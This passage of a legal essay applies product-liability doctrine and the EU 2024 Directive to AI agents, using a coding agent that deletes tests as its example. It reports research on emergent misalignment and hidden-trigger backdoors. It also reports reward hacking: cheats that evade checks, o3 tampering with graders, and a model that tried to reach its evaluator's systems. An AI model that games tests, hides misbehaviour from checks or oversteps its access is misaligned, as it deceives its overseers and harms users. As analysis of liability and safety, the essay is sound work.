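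In a real case, the parties would probably argue most about the failure rates. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, a tester needs about three million sessions without a failure. A developer may be able to run trials on that scale, but a customer with one bad session cannot. The customer's chances of winning may therefore depend on whether the court follows section 2(b) or Tobriner's rule about the burden of proof.

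### Specification or weights

The calculation matters only if a court treats the agent's behaviour as a question of design. The court must first decide what the "design" of a trained model is.

A model's design could mean the developer's written specification of how the model should behave. An agent that deletes tests has departed from that specification, which looks like a manufacturing defect, and the developer's care is no excuse. The design could also mean the training process and the weights it produced. Every copy then matches the design, so the claimant has to show that the design itself was defective.

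Tobriner wrote that a product with a manufacturing defect "differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other ostensibly identical units", which supports both readings. Deleting the tests was not the intended result, but every other copy of the agent has the same tendency. In a bottling plant, a cracked bottle usually meets both descriptions, because it differs from the other bottles and from what the bottler intended.

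#### The case for the specification

The specification reading fits the Texas rule in *Ledesma*, under which a manufacturing defect is a deviation from the maker's specifications or "planned output". Some developers publish enough about their plans, as Anthropic does in its written statement of values, for a claimant to compare the agent's conduct with them without knowing anything about the weights.

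The reading also fits the reasons for treating design more leniently than manufacture. Designers make trade-offs, and courts are reluctant to condemn a trade-off just because someone got hurt. A manufacturer that leaves out a roll bar may save money or make the machine easier to use. But nobody at the developer chose to accept deleted tests in exchange for some other benefit.

Almost every accident departs from what the manufacturer intended. Lull, for example, did not intend its loader to tip over. If "intended design" includes the hope that nothing will go wrong, every design defect is also a manufacturing defect, which is what the Texas court wanted to avoid. The 1998 Restatement's commentary, which CALI reprints in a footnote to the case, describes a manufacturing defect as a "physical departure from a product's intended design". A model that behaves badly while its software runs correctly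 does not fit that description well.

If a court treated a published list of good behaviours as the design specification, it could also encourage developers to make the list shorter or vaguer, since that would be the easiest way to limit their liability. The specification reading is therefore more convincing for concrete commitments, such as "the agent will not delete files without approval", than for a general aim to be honest or careful.

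#### The case for the weights

Miriam Buiten, who studies the economics of liability, expects AI to make design defects more important and manufacturing defects less so. Copying software introduces little variation, and the important decisions are about data, model structure and testing. In the United States, more claimants would then have to meet a standard close to negligence, which requires them to prove more.

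An advantage of the weights reading is that it directs attention to decisions people made. In the case of the deleted tests, jurors could ask why the training score did not depend on how the agent passed, or why the agent could edit the test files. They would not have to work out what the developer "really" intended.

Judging a design by whether it is reasonable can leave injured people uncompensated. In the invented example, 100 failures a year remain even with the $5 million safeguard, and they cause $2 million of harm. If no further precaution is worth its cost, the design is reasonable and the injured customers bear their own losses, whereas under the specification reading the developer compensates them. The developer has a reason to install the safeguard under either reading. Under the specification reading, for example, it would spend $5 million on the safeguard and $2 million on compensation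 instead of paying $20 million for all 1,000 failures. The choice of reading mainly decides who pays for failures that no reasonable design would have prevented.

A court could also treat the training plan as the design. Suppose the developer's staff meant to remove examples of programmers switching off tests, but a bug in their software left the examples in. The model would depart from the plan even though every copy was identical, like a whole batch of bottles made from contaminated glass. This approach would cover mistakes in carrying out the plan, but not a plan that the staff followed exactly and that still produced an agent that deletes tests.

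### Judging the fleet, or judging who had control

According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* (2017), Geistfeld distinguished automated-vehicle crashes caused by a malfunction of the operating system from those that happen while the system functions as designed. If a programming error caused the malfunction, the manufacturer would be strictly liable. If the system was functioning as designed, a court would look at the performance of the whole fleet, because the cars share what they learn and in effect have a single driver. A manufacturer might avoid liability for the design if it warned buyers about the remaining risk and its fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

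Fleet data are a sensible place to start, since one crash reveals little about a system that drives millions of miles. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Road deaths and injuries provide a baseline for human drivers, but there is no comparable record of how often human programmers delete tests their code was supposed to pass. Even for cars, a fleet could be twice as safe as human drivers on average and still lack a $5 million safeguard that would prevent $18 million of harm. Someone also still has to decide whether an agent that deletes tests is malfunctioning or working as designed, which is the same disagreement about specifications and weights.

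Buiten suggests choosing the standard instead by asking who controlled the risk and who knew about it. Manufacturers control what happens in the factory, so strict liability suits manufacturing flaws. It also suits serious dangers that remain in normal use and that consumers cannot easily recognise, because buyers can then learn something about the risk from a higher price. A standard closer to negligence suits ordinary design choices, where careful use can also prevent accidents. Users should generally bear the consequences of obvious dangers and misuse, unless the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it cheaply.

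Autonomous AI disturbs this arrangement because users lose control and developers do not fully gain it. Buiten proposes sharing responsibility between them. Developers would answer for design and testing. Users would answer for supervising systems that still need it, and even the user of a highly autonomous system chose to use it.

In the case of the deleted tests, the developer could have measured how often the agent deleted tests, and the software firm could have restricted the agent's permissions or read its changes. The customer could do none of this and may not even have known that an agent was involved. Buiten's approach would therefore place the loss on the developer, the software firm or both. It does not determine how to divide the loss between them, and a court would need evidence about what each knew. Strict liability could also raise the price of an AI system that is safer than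 what it replaces, and so delay its use.

### When the claimant cannot identify the defect

A claimant who cannot say what was wrong with a product may be able to use the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement lets jurors infer that a defect existed at the time of sale without proof of what it was. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have been caused entirely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. The doctrine seems useful when the product is a model that nobody can fully explain.

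Porter (2026) interpreted the doctrine narrowly for a federal appeals court in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*. Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason on a highway in the US Virgin Islands, causing her to crash. The airbag control module recorded neither the crash nor the deployment. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did.

Porter held that Coates could not use the doctrine, because it is for people who, through no fault of their own, cannot examine the product. The missing data made her case harder, but she still had the vehicle and the module. Porter acknowledged that other courts disagree about this. Coates would have lost anyway, because after 14 years, three owners and several repairs she could not show that the defect was there when Ford sold the vehicle. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court wrote that a malfunction alone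 is generally not enough to prove a defect in Texas.

A developer could cite *Coates* and point out that the model's weights still exist. But Coates's experts had her vehicle in front of them, while a customer who uses a model over the internet usually cannot inspect the weights, and can repeat the same request only if the developer still offers that version. Porter's reason for limiting the doctrine therefore seems to favour such a customer. The age of the product also matters less, because weights do not wear out. A later failure is good evidence about the model as first sold, unless someone has retrained it or changed the software around it.

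Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) describes a court's refusal to apply the doctrine when the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. Applied to AI, this would give developers another answer if they had told customers that coding agents sometimes delete tests. But the same warning would hurt them in a design claim, because it shows that they foresaw the risk, and they could hardly argue that the behaviour was unpredictable.

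### What a safer model would look like

A claimant who has to propose a reasonable alternative design for a model has more options than changing the weights.

| Alternative | For the deleted tests | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Different reward | Score the code with extra checks that the agent cannot edit | A retrained model deletes fewer tests |
| Different data | Remove examples of programmers switching off tests | A retrained model deletes fewer tests |
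| Filter | Block commands that delete test files | The same session, repeated with the filter on |
| Monitoring | Alert a person when a test disappears | The share of past deletions that the monitor catches |
| Narrower release | Let the agent work only on disposable copies | Lower losses among customers who already work that way |
| No release | Keep the agent off the market | Total harm greater than total benefit |

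Filters, monitors and limits on access are the easiest to test, because an expert can run the same model with and without them. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without the option to stop and ask for help. Testing a different reward or different data means training another model, and usually only a developer can afford to train a large one. Tobriner's rule would make the most difference here, because the developer would have to show that the alternative was not worth adopting.

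A claimant can also compare the product with one that already exists. In *Barker*, the manufacturer's own expert admitted that a competitor offered stabilising arms as an option on a taller loader. With AI, the comparison might be with a rival's agent or another product from the same developer. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so a claimant could easily show that a developer can add or remove safeguards without training a new model.

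The most obvious comparison is often the improved version that the developer releases after the accident. Federal courts generally do not let claimants use it to prove a defect, but they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes that. California courts have been more willing to admit such evidence in strict liability cases.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts examine a system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. This would help claimants who can see what a system does but cannot inspect the model. The approach is better suited to showing that people were careless than that a product was defective, and an impressive list of safeguards does not prove that any of them works.

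"No release" is a weaker proposal because it removes the product instead of making it safer. Henderson and Twerski note that the Restatement requires an alternative in most cases but not all. Its commentary allows for designs so dangerous and of so little use that no alternative is necessary, but a coding agent that thousands of firms find valuable is unlikely to qualify. Buiten suggests that regulators may have to restrict or ban a system if its risk is unacceptable and no safer design exists.

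### When one fix causes another failure

Changing a model to prevent one failure can make it worse at something else. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests worsened performance on ordinary tasks. A model that learns to refuse risky commands may also refuse necessary ones.

Courts have dealt with this problem in vehicle design. Tobriner discussed an earlier case in which a car exploded in a collision and the claimant blamed the position of the fuel tank. It was relevant whether a different position would have prevented that explosion but created a greater danger in more common accidents. New Jersey Courts make the same point in their model jury instructions, which describe the missing alternative design as "practical, feasible, and safer overall".

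Suppose the $5 million safeguard in the invented example also causes a new type of failure in 1 session in 500,000, or 200 times a year. If each new failure costs $20,000, the safeguard causes $4 million of harm and prevents $18 million, so it is still worth its price. If each costs $100,000, the safeguard causes $20 million of harm, more than it prevents, and the developer was right to leave it out. Both cases have the same number of new failures, so a claimant or developer who counts failures without measuring their severity could reach the wrong answer.

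The objection is strongest against retraining, which can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and weaker against locking the test files, which doesn't alter the model's weights. But an agent that can no longer delete a test might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer without fixing the fault. An expert who counted only deletions would miss this and judge the lock a success.

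Both sides therefore need results from the same broad set of tests, with and without the change. A developer that considered the change before release should already have some of these results. If it has none, its claim that the change would have caused other problems is a guess, which would not be enough under Tobriner's rule.

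## Risks that nobody could have known

A developer can accept that a safer design was possible but argue that, when it released the model, nobody anywhere could have known the design was dangerous. This is the most defensible form of the third premise, that what nobody can foresee is not a defect. American lawyers call this argument a state-of-the-art defence, although they also use that phrase for the question of whether a safer design was technically possible. Europeans call it the development-risk defence. Courts worked out its limits in cases about asbestos, antibiotics and blood.

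### Asbestos and tetracycline

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow the defence at all in claims about missing warnings. The case combined six lawsuits over workers' exposure to asbestos, some of it dating from the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors thought only textile-mill workers, who breathed far more dust, were in danger. The workers disputed this, but the court assumed the manufacturers were right and held that it made no difference.

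Justice Pashman, who wrote the opinion, regarded the defence as a negligence argument that did not belong in a strict-liability case. In his view, a product is still unsafe even if science has not yet discovered the danger. The manufacturer can insure against the losses and add the premium to the price, which a sick worker cannot do. Pashman also pointed out that the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a manufacturer that must pay for undiscovered hazards has a reason to look for them. He also thought that a trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would confuse jurors and require experts in the history of science to speculate.

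The point about research applies well to AI, because developers have far better access to their own models than anyone else does. But Pashman left open whether the same rule should cover missing safety devices, and a design claim about a coding agent is closer to those cases than to cases about missing warnings.

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from that position in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, gave her the tetracycline antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was very young. Its manufacturer, Lederle, added a warning about tooth discolouration in December 1963 and said it had not known of the danger earlier.

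The experts disagreed about how much the existing research had revealed. A 1956 article reported that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article reported that 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses had dark stains on their teeth. Lederle's expert replied that ordinary patients took much less, and that Declomycin had gone on sale only in 1959, too recently for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth.

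A jury had found for Lederle, but the court ordered a new trial. Justice Schreiber wrote that manufacturers must warn only of dangers they knew or should have known about, since "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing". But the law treats a manufacturer as an expert that keeps up with research and may have to run its own tests. A substantial number of complaints from doctors or consumers can be enough to require a warning. The manufacturer must also prove that the information was unavailable. The court did not overrule *Beshada* but confined it to its own circumstances, and three justices who had joined that opinion also joined this one.

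New Jersey's legislature later adopted a different rule. As Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains, a manufacturer that complied with the technological state of the art at the time of sale has an absolute defence to a design claim, but not to a warning claim. The statute also protects a manufacturer that gives an adequate warning about a danger it discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the sale.

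Under *Feldman*, the developer of the agent that deleted the tests would have trouble pleading ignorance. Users' public complaints about deleted tests resemble the doctors' letters, and even if the developer had never read them, it would have to explain why an expert could not have read them. The case would be harder to decide if researchers had seen the failure only in a rival's model, as it was for Declomycin when the evidence concerned other tetracyclines.

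### The most advanced knowledge within reach

European law separates two questions that the third premise combines. A court first decides whether the product was defective, which it can be even if nobody could have discovered the danger. The court then decides whether the producer can escape liability because the defect was undiscoverable. To do so under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the producer had to prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect.

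The United Kingdom's version was more lenient to producers. Under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence, since a company could escape liability by showing that it had followed its industry's usual precautions.

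In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice set a strict standard but left the British statute in place. The court presumes that a producer has the most advanced knowledge in existence, from any field, regardless of its industry's customs or what the particular company knew. The Commission lost because no British court had yet interpreted the statute, and it could not show that British courts would interpret it inconsistently with this standard.

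The judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation, and left the details to national courts. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised them, had thought that an American academic's article in an English-language journal circulated worldwide would be accessible, but that a study published in Chinese by a researcher in Manchuria would not. Machine translation has made that example look dated.

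AI researchers post much of their work online, so a developer will rarely succeed by arguing that published findings were inaccessible. That argument could matter when a laboratory discovers a failure and does not disclose it. A rival could plausibly say that it had no access to the finding, but the laboratory could hardly argue that nobody was able to discover the defect.

### The infected blood

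The English High Court applied the defence in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since 1 March 1988, when the 1987 Act came into force. One was a boy who needed a transfusion at seven after a road accident and later cleared the virus. Another was a woman who had routine surgery at 45 and eventually needed a new liver. None of the claimants accused the blood service of negligence in this trial.

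Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. British blood services had screened all donations for hepatitis B since December 1972, but some patients still fell ill. By 1975 researchers recognised that something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses was responsible, and they called the illness non-A non-B hepatitis. In the mid-1980s, the leading British specialist thought that about 3% of transfusion recipients caught it, which later turned out to be too high.

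Nobody could detect the virus in a bag of blood, however. Scientists at the American company Chiron identified it only in the spring of 1988. Another company, Ortho, disclosed the details of a screening test in April 1989, and England and Wales began routine screening on 1 September 1991. Before that, two indirect tests were available. One measured a liver enzyme that drinking or obesity could also raise, and the other checked for signs that a donor had once had hepatitis B. American blood banks started using both in 1986, but the British service used neither.

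Mr Justice Burton first decided that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free from infection. Doctors knew about the risk but had not told patients, who were not expecting "a form of Russian roulette". Burton refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections, or at what cost. English judges in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018) later disagreed with that refusal, so his view of what makes a product defective is less secure than his view of the defence.

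The defence depended on what "the defect" meant. The blood service said it meant the virus in a particular bag, which no one could have discovered before there was a test. The claimants said it meant the risk that bags of blood would carry this infection, which specialists had known about for years. Burton agreed with the claimants. A producer that keeps supplying a product despite a risk it knows about, or should know about from accessible information, does so "at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. The defence exists to encourage innovation by protecting producers from unknown risks, but the blood service's reading would have extended it to a risk that was already known.

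This was a harsh result for a public body that had to supply blood and was not accused of carelessness. Burton answered that such a supplier should accept responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or otherwise. New Jersey's courts had gone the other way in *Brody v. Overlook Hospital* (1975), refusing to impose strict liability on a hospital for blood infected with undetectable hepatitis, mainly because of the public interest in services vital to health. The court in *Feldman* declined to extend that protection to drug companies, which sell products for profit, and most AI developers would face the same objection.

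### Bags of blood and sessions with an agent

Many AI failures resemble the infected bags. Suppose a developer knows from its trials that a coding agent wrongly deletes files in about 1 session in 100,000, but cannot predict which session. If a session is like a bag, the defence fails under Burton's reasoning, because the developer knew of the risk and kept selling the agent.

A developer could reply that it sells a model, not a series of sessions. The blood service argued similarly that all its blood was equally defective because every bag carried the risk. Burton called this "a very philosophical approach" and said that it would apply equally to a tyre maker if one in a million of its tyres was weak. For a model, the argument is literally true, because every copy has the same weights and the same tendency to delete files.

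The reply may make it harder to prove that the system is defective, but it weakens the developer's argument that the defect could not have been discovered. Burton found it easy to call a bag defective when it differed from the other bags. He expected more difficulty with what he called a standard product, whose dangerous feature is in every copy, because a court then has to compare it with rival products and consider its price and warnings. But if the defect is a tendency in every copy, there is no hidden instance left to discover, and a developer that has measured the tendency has found the defect.

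A better argument is that the public knows about the risk. Burton accepted that a known risk might not make a product defective if the public fully understood it and found it socially acceptable. Hospital patients knew nothing about non-A non-B hepatitis, whereas many users of coding agents know that the agents make mistakes. However, users learn little about the chance of losing their files from a vague notice that AI can be wrong.

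Burton's rule requires evidence of a recognisable kind of failure that recurs, but not an explanation of it. By the 1980s, specialists could recognise non-A non-B hepatitis, knew a typical laboratory sign of it and had estimates of how often it occurred, although they did not know its cause. Deleted tests and invented court cases also qualify, even though nobody can trace either to particular weights. A kind of failure that no one had yet observed would not qualify under a general warning that "a model may do something unexpected". That is true of every model, just as "blood may carry an unknown germ" was true long before anyone had noticed this hepatitis, so neither statement describes a known risk in a useful sense.

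### What the 2024 Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released on that one day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 Directive still governs earlier products. These are the provisions that matter most for a trained model:

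| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 4(1) | Software is a product |
| 7(1) | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires |
| 7(2)(c) | Courts consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release |
| 4(5) and 7(2)(e) | A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control of the product, and courts consider when that control ended |
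| 11(1)(c) and 11(2) | A manufacturer can normally escape if the defect arose after release, but not if it came from software within the manufacturer's control |
| 11(1)(e) | The development-risk defence |
| 18 | Member states may limit or remove that defence |

The recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, include AI systems as examples of software and treat their developers as manufacturers, whether customers download the software or use it over the internet. Information still does not count as a product, so the difficulty in *Garcia* of separating an app from its ideas may come up in Europe too. Under Recital 31, a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, which weakens the argument that users knew AI makes mistakes.

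Recital 32 is the strongest point against the developer's defence. Under the recital, a company that builds a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable when that behaviour hurts someone. This seems to conflict with Article 11(1)(e), which excuses defects that nobody could discover. The two are consistent if "unexpected" means that the behaviour surprised the manufacturer. The developer is then liable unless it proves that the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. Recitals do not create rules of their own, so courts may have to decide how far this one goes.

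When the risk could have been known may matter even more. The 1985 defence depended only on what people could have known when the product went into circulation. The new one refers to knowledge at that time "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the reading that the defence ends once the defect becomes discoverable. On that reading, a developer that runs its model on its own servers and can replace it at any time would have to keep up with research for as long as it offers the model.

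The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The customer that lost two days of orders would get nothing, but someone whose agent deleted irreplaceable family photographs could claim compensation. The Directive also makes evidence easier to obtain and, in some circumstances, presumes a defect.

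### What member states have done with the defence

Article 18 lets states depart from the defence in two ways. A state that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Burton notes that Luxembourg and Finland removed the defence under the 1985 Directive. A state may also introduce a new exception to the defence, but only for specific categories of product, for reasons of public interest and no more broadly than necessary. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try to use this second route to remove the defence for general-purpose AI models. Pashman's argument about research incentives would support the change, but developers would answer that Europe already makes innovation expensive.

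All 27 EU states had to change their national law by 9 December 2026, but in June 2026 Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted published draft bills in only about a third of them. Later that month, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that Hungary had finished and that Austria had not published a draft. Hungary kept the development-risk defence but limited it for pharmaceuticals.

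Germany's government adopted a bill on 17 December 2025 that, according to the *PLD Implementation Tracker*, aims to copy the Directive one-to-one. Such a law would include the defence. In France, a member of parliament asked the government when it would present a bill, but the tracker recorded no answer.

If a state is late in adopting the directive into national law, someone injured by an AI model in early 2027 may have to argue under rules that do not explicitly cover software. A person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, although courts must interpret their existing law in line with it where they can.

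Companies have not relied on the defence much. A study by Fondazione Rosselli for the European Commission in the early 2000s found its use in Europe "still rather limited". Few products at that time could behave in ways their makers did not expect.

### The strongest candidate for an unforeseen failure

The best example of a surprising AI behaviour is probably emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow task starts to behave badly in many unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the about 6,000 examples contained a request for coding help and an answer with an undisclosed security flaw.

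The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The comparison models make general damage from extra training a less likely explanation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose did not show it either. Since that code had the same flaws, the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

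Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This gives a developer strong evidence that a competent expert would not have predicted the behaviour, because people usually find a result less surprising once they know it is true, and these researchers gave their ratings without knowing which results were real.

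However, the survey measured what researchers expected, while the European defence depends on what they could have discovered. The misalignment was easy to discover, because if a fifth of the answers to such questions are misaligned, a tester who asks 20 of them has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. Betley's team also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A tester who did not know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and find nothing. Now that researchers have published this result, hidden triggers are much like the infected blood, a known risk whose individual instances cannot be detected.

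### When developers must be taken to know

The earliest plausible date for developers to have had notice of the risk is 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* reported that extra training could undo a model's safeguards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as a related but different failure. A model that has lost its safeguards carries out harmful requests it would once have refused, whereas an emergently misaligned model can act harmfully towards someone who didn't ask for anything harmful. A court that held developers to the 2023 date would be defining the risk very broadly, as "fine-tuning can make a model less safe".

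A claimant could argue that a risk can be knowable before anyone publishes it. Pashman described a hazard as knowable if a scientist could have found it with the tests then available, and in 2024 anyone with access to a fine-tuning service could have run this experiment. Under that definition, the defence would almost disappear for AI, because developers can test a model for nearly anything they think of. Burton's narrower test is whether accessible information revealed the risk. It suits emergent misalignment better, because before February 2025 no one had a reason to ask a coding model about enslaving humans.

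The European standard has been hard for a developer to meet since the day Betley's team published its paper. The paper was free to read, in English, and about one of the best-known models in the world. The rule in *Commission v United Kingdom* gives an industry no grace period to study a new finding.

For a few months, a developer could still reasonably object that one experiment on deliberately flawed code did not reveal a defect in its own product. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, June 2025) then found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields and after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. Good advice did not cause it. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, so a developer could no longer say that the problem had no practical remedy.

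Developers' best remaining argument comes from the same study, which found that training on ordinary data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records is therefore in a different position from one that uses thousands of examples of sabotage. The form of the behaviour also varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations, so someone who knew about the first pattern had not necessarily been warned of the second.

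Developers can add that scientists still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* describes one explanation, that a general tendency to misbehave is simpler and more stable for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says that the competing accounts rest on such different models and data that nobody can yet test them against one another. This uncertainty should count for little in a legal case. The blood service had known about non-A non-B hepatitis for more than a decade before anyone saw the virus, and it lost its case. By November 2026, researchers had found emergent misalignment in models of different families and sizes and with different fine-tuning methods. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) already cited work on defences that developers can apply during training.

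Under European law, the point at which the risk became knowable is therefore best dated to February 2025 for models trained on covertly insecure code, and to June 2025 for bad training data more generally. An American court applying *Feldman* might allow a little longer for an expert to read and repeat the research, but probably not past the end of 2025. The exact date hardly matters under the new Directive, which covers only products released after 8 December 2026. Emergent misalignment, the strongest example of an unforeseen failure, became public knowledge almost two years before the Directive's defence could apply to it.

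The developer may not be the right defendant, however, since customers do much of the fine-tuning. Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. But under Article 4(5), a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, runs the training on its own computers and can inspect the data has arguably authorised the modification. The developer has a much better case that the customer made a new product if the customer downloaded the weights and retrained them privately.

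## Reward hacking

Emergent misalignment surprised experts in 2025, but reward hacking was foreseeable by then. Researchers were writing about it in 2016, and simple arithmetic explains why training produces it. The developer of the agent that deleted the tests will therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, but it can argue more convincingly that the behaviour is hard to train away.

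### How a score teaches a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a coding model attempts each exercise many times, and a grader, which may be just a set of tests, scores every attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above average and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. Because the algorithm uses only the scores, the model can be rewarded as much for deleting a test as for fixing the fault.

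Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability *p* = 0.3 and a cheat passes with probability *q* = 0.6. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If the model cheats in 10 of its first 100 attempts, about 6 of the 10 cheats and 27 of the 90 honest attempts pass, so the average score is about 0.33. Cheats score above this average, at 0.6, and honest attempts score below it, at 0.3, so the model will cheat more in the next round. Chance matters at the start because the algorithm cannot reinforce a cheat that the model never tries.

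The developer can add a check that catches a cheat with probability *d* and then deducts *c* points. Training now reinforces cheating when

*q*(1 − *d*) − *cd* > *p*

With *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, cheating earns 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Honest work earns 0.3, so training favours it.

The same check may fail on a harder exercise. If *p* drops to 0.1, cheating again earns more reward on average than honest work. If the exercise is impossible, perhaps because one of the tests contains a mistake, *p* is 0 and honest work earns nothing. Without a penalty, even a cheat that works once in a thousand attempts then earns more on average than honest work. With the penalty of 0.2, the developer would have to catch more than 75% of the cheats to stop training from reinforcing them, compared with 37.5% on the original exercise.

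The formula simplifies real training, in which developers combine several scores and also train models to follow instructions. But developers can still use it to identify changes they can make, such as removing impossible exercises, making the grader harder to fool, looking for cheating more carefully or punishing it more heavily.

Penalising the cheats a check detects can push a model towards cheats that are harder to detect. Suppose the model also finds a subtler cheat that passes half the time and that the check catches only 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.43, more than that of honest work, so training discourages the obvious cheat but still favours the subtler one over honest work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns of this effect. It suggests that developers who detect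 a cheat should repair the flaw in the grader, which lowers *q*, instead of penalising the model.

None of this depends on computer code. A user's approval is also a score, and a model can learn to earn it with flattery.

### What developers knew, and when

In an early example from 2016, an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published that year by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, listed reward hacking among the practical problems the field had to solve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes another early case, in which a digital claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was meant to grab. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that researchers have "long known" that AI systems exploit loopholes,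 and that developers must therefore design training tasks carefully.

A claimant could use this history to show that developers knew about reward hacking. It is weaker evidence that they should have expected a commercial coding agent to sabotage a customer's work. As METR points out, the boat agent knew nothing about races, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on some of its tests. On a task that called for fast code, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer where the grader had stored it, returned that answer, and switched off the step that measured its speed. When the testers asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, possibly because it could read the whole grading program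 there.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions, according to a table that Rogero reprints. The rate was still 80% when the testers added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when they asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Zhong and colleagues had far more success with a prompt that told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. Their prompt may have worked better because it gave the model an acceptable way to fail.

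In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave newer models hacking exercises with set rules and found that every model it tested sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

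AISI had set up one exercise incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The arithmetic implies that a model trained on impossible exercises would keep trying to cheat like this, although AISI did not establish that this model had been trained on any.

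Customers were complaining too, and Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post complaints are not a random sample of users, so the collection cannot show how often agents cheat. But it can help show the kind of notice that mattered in *Feldman*, the tetracycline case.

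### Anthropic's study of its own kind of training

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence against the view that agents' cheating on tests is a nuisance confined to tests, which a developer could hold even while knowing about the cheating. Its researchers examined how models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in production behaved elsewhere.

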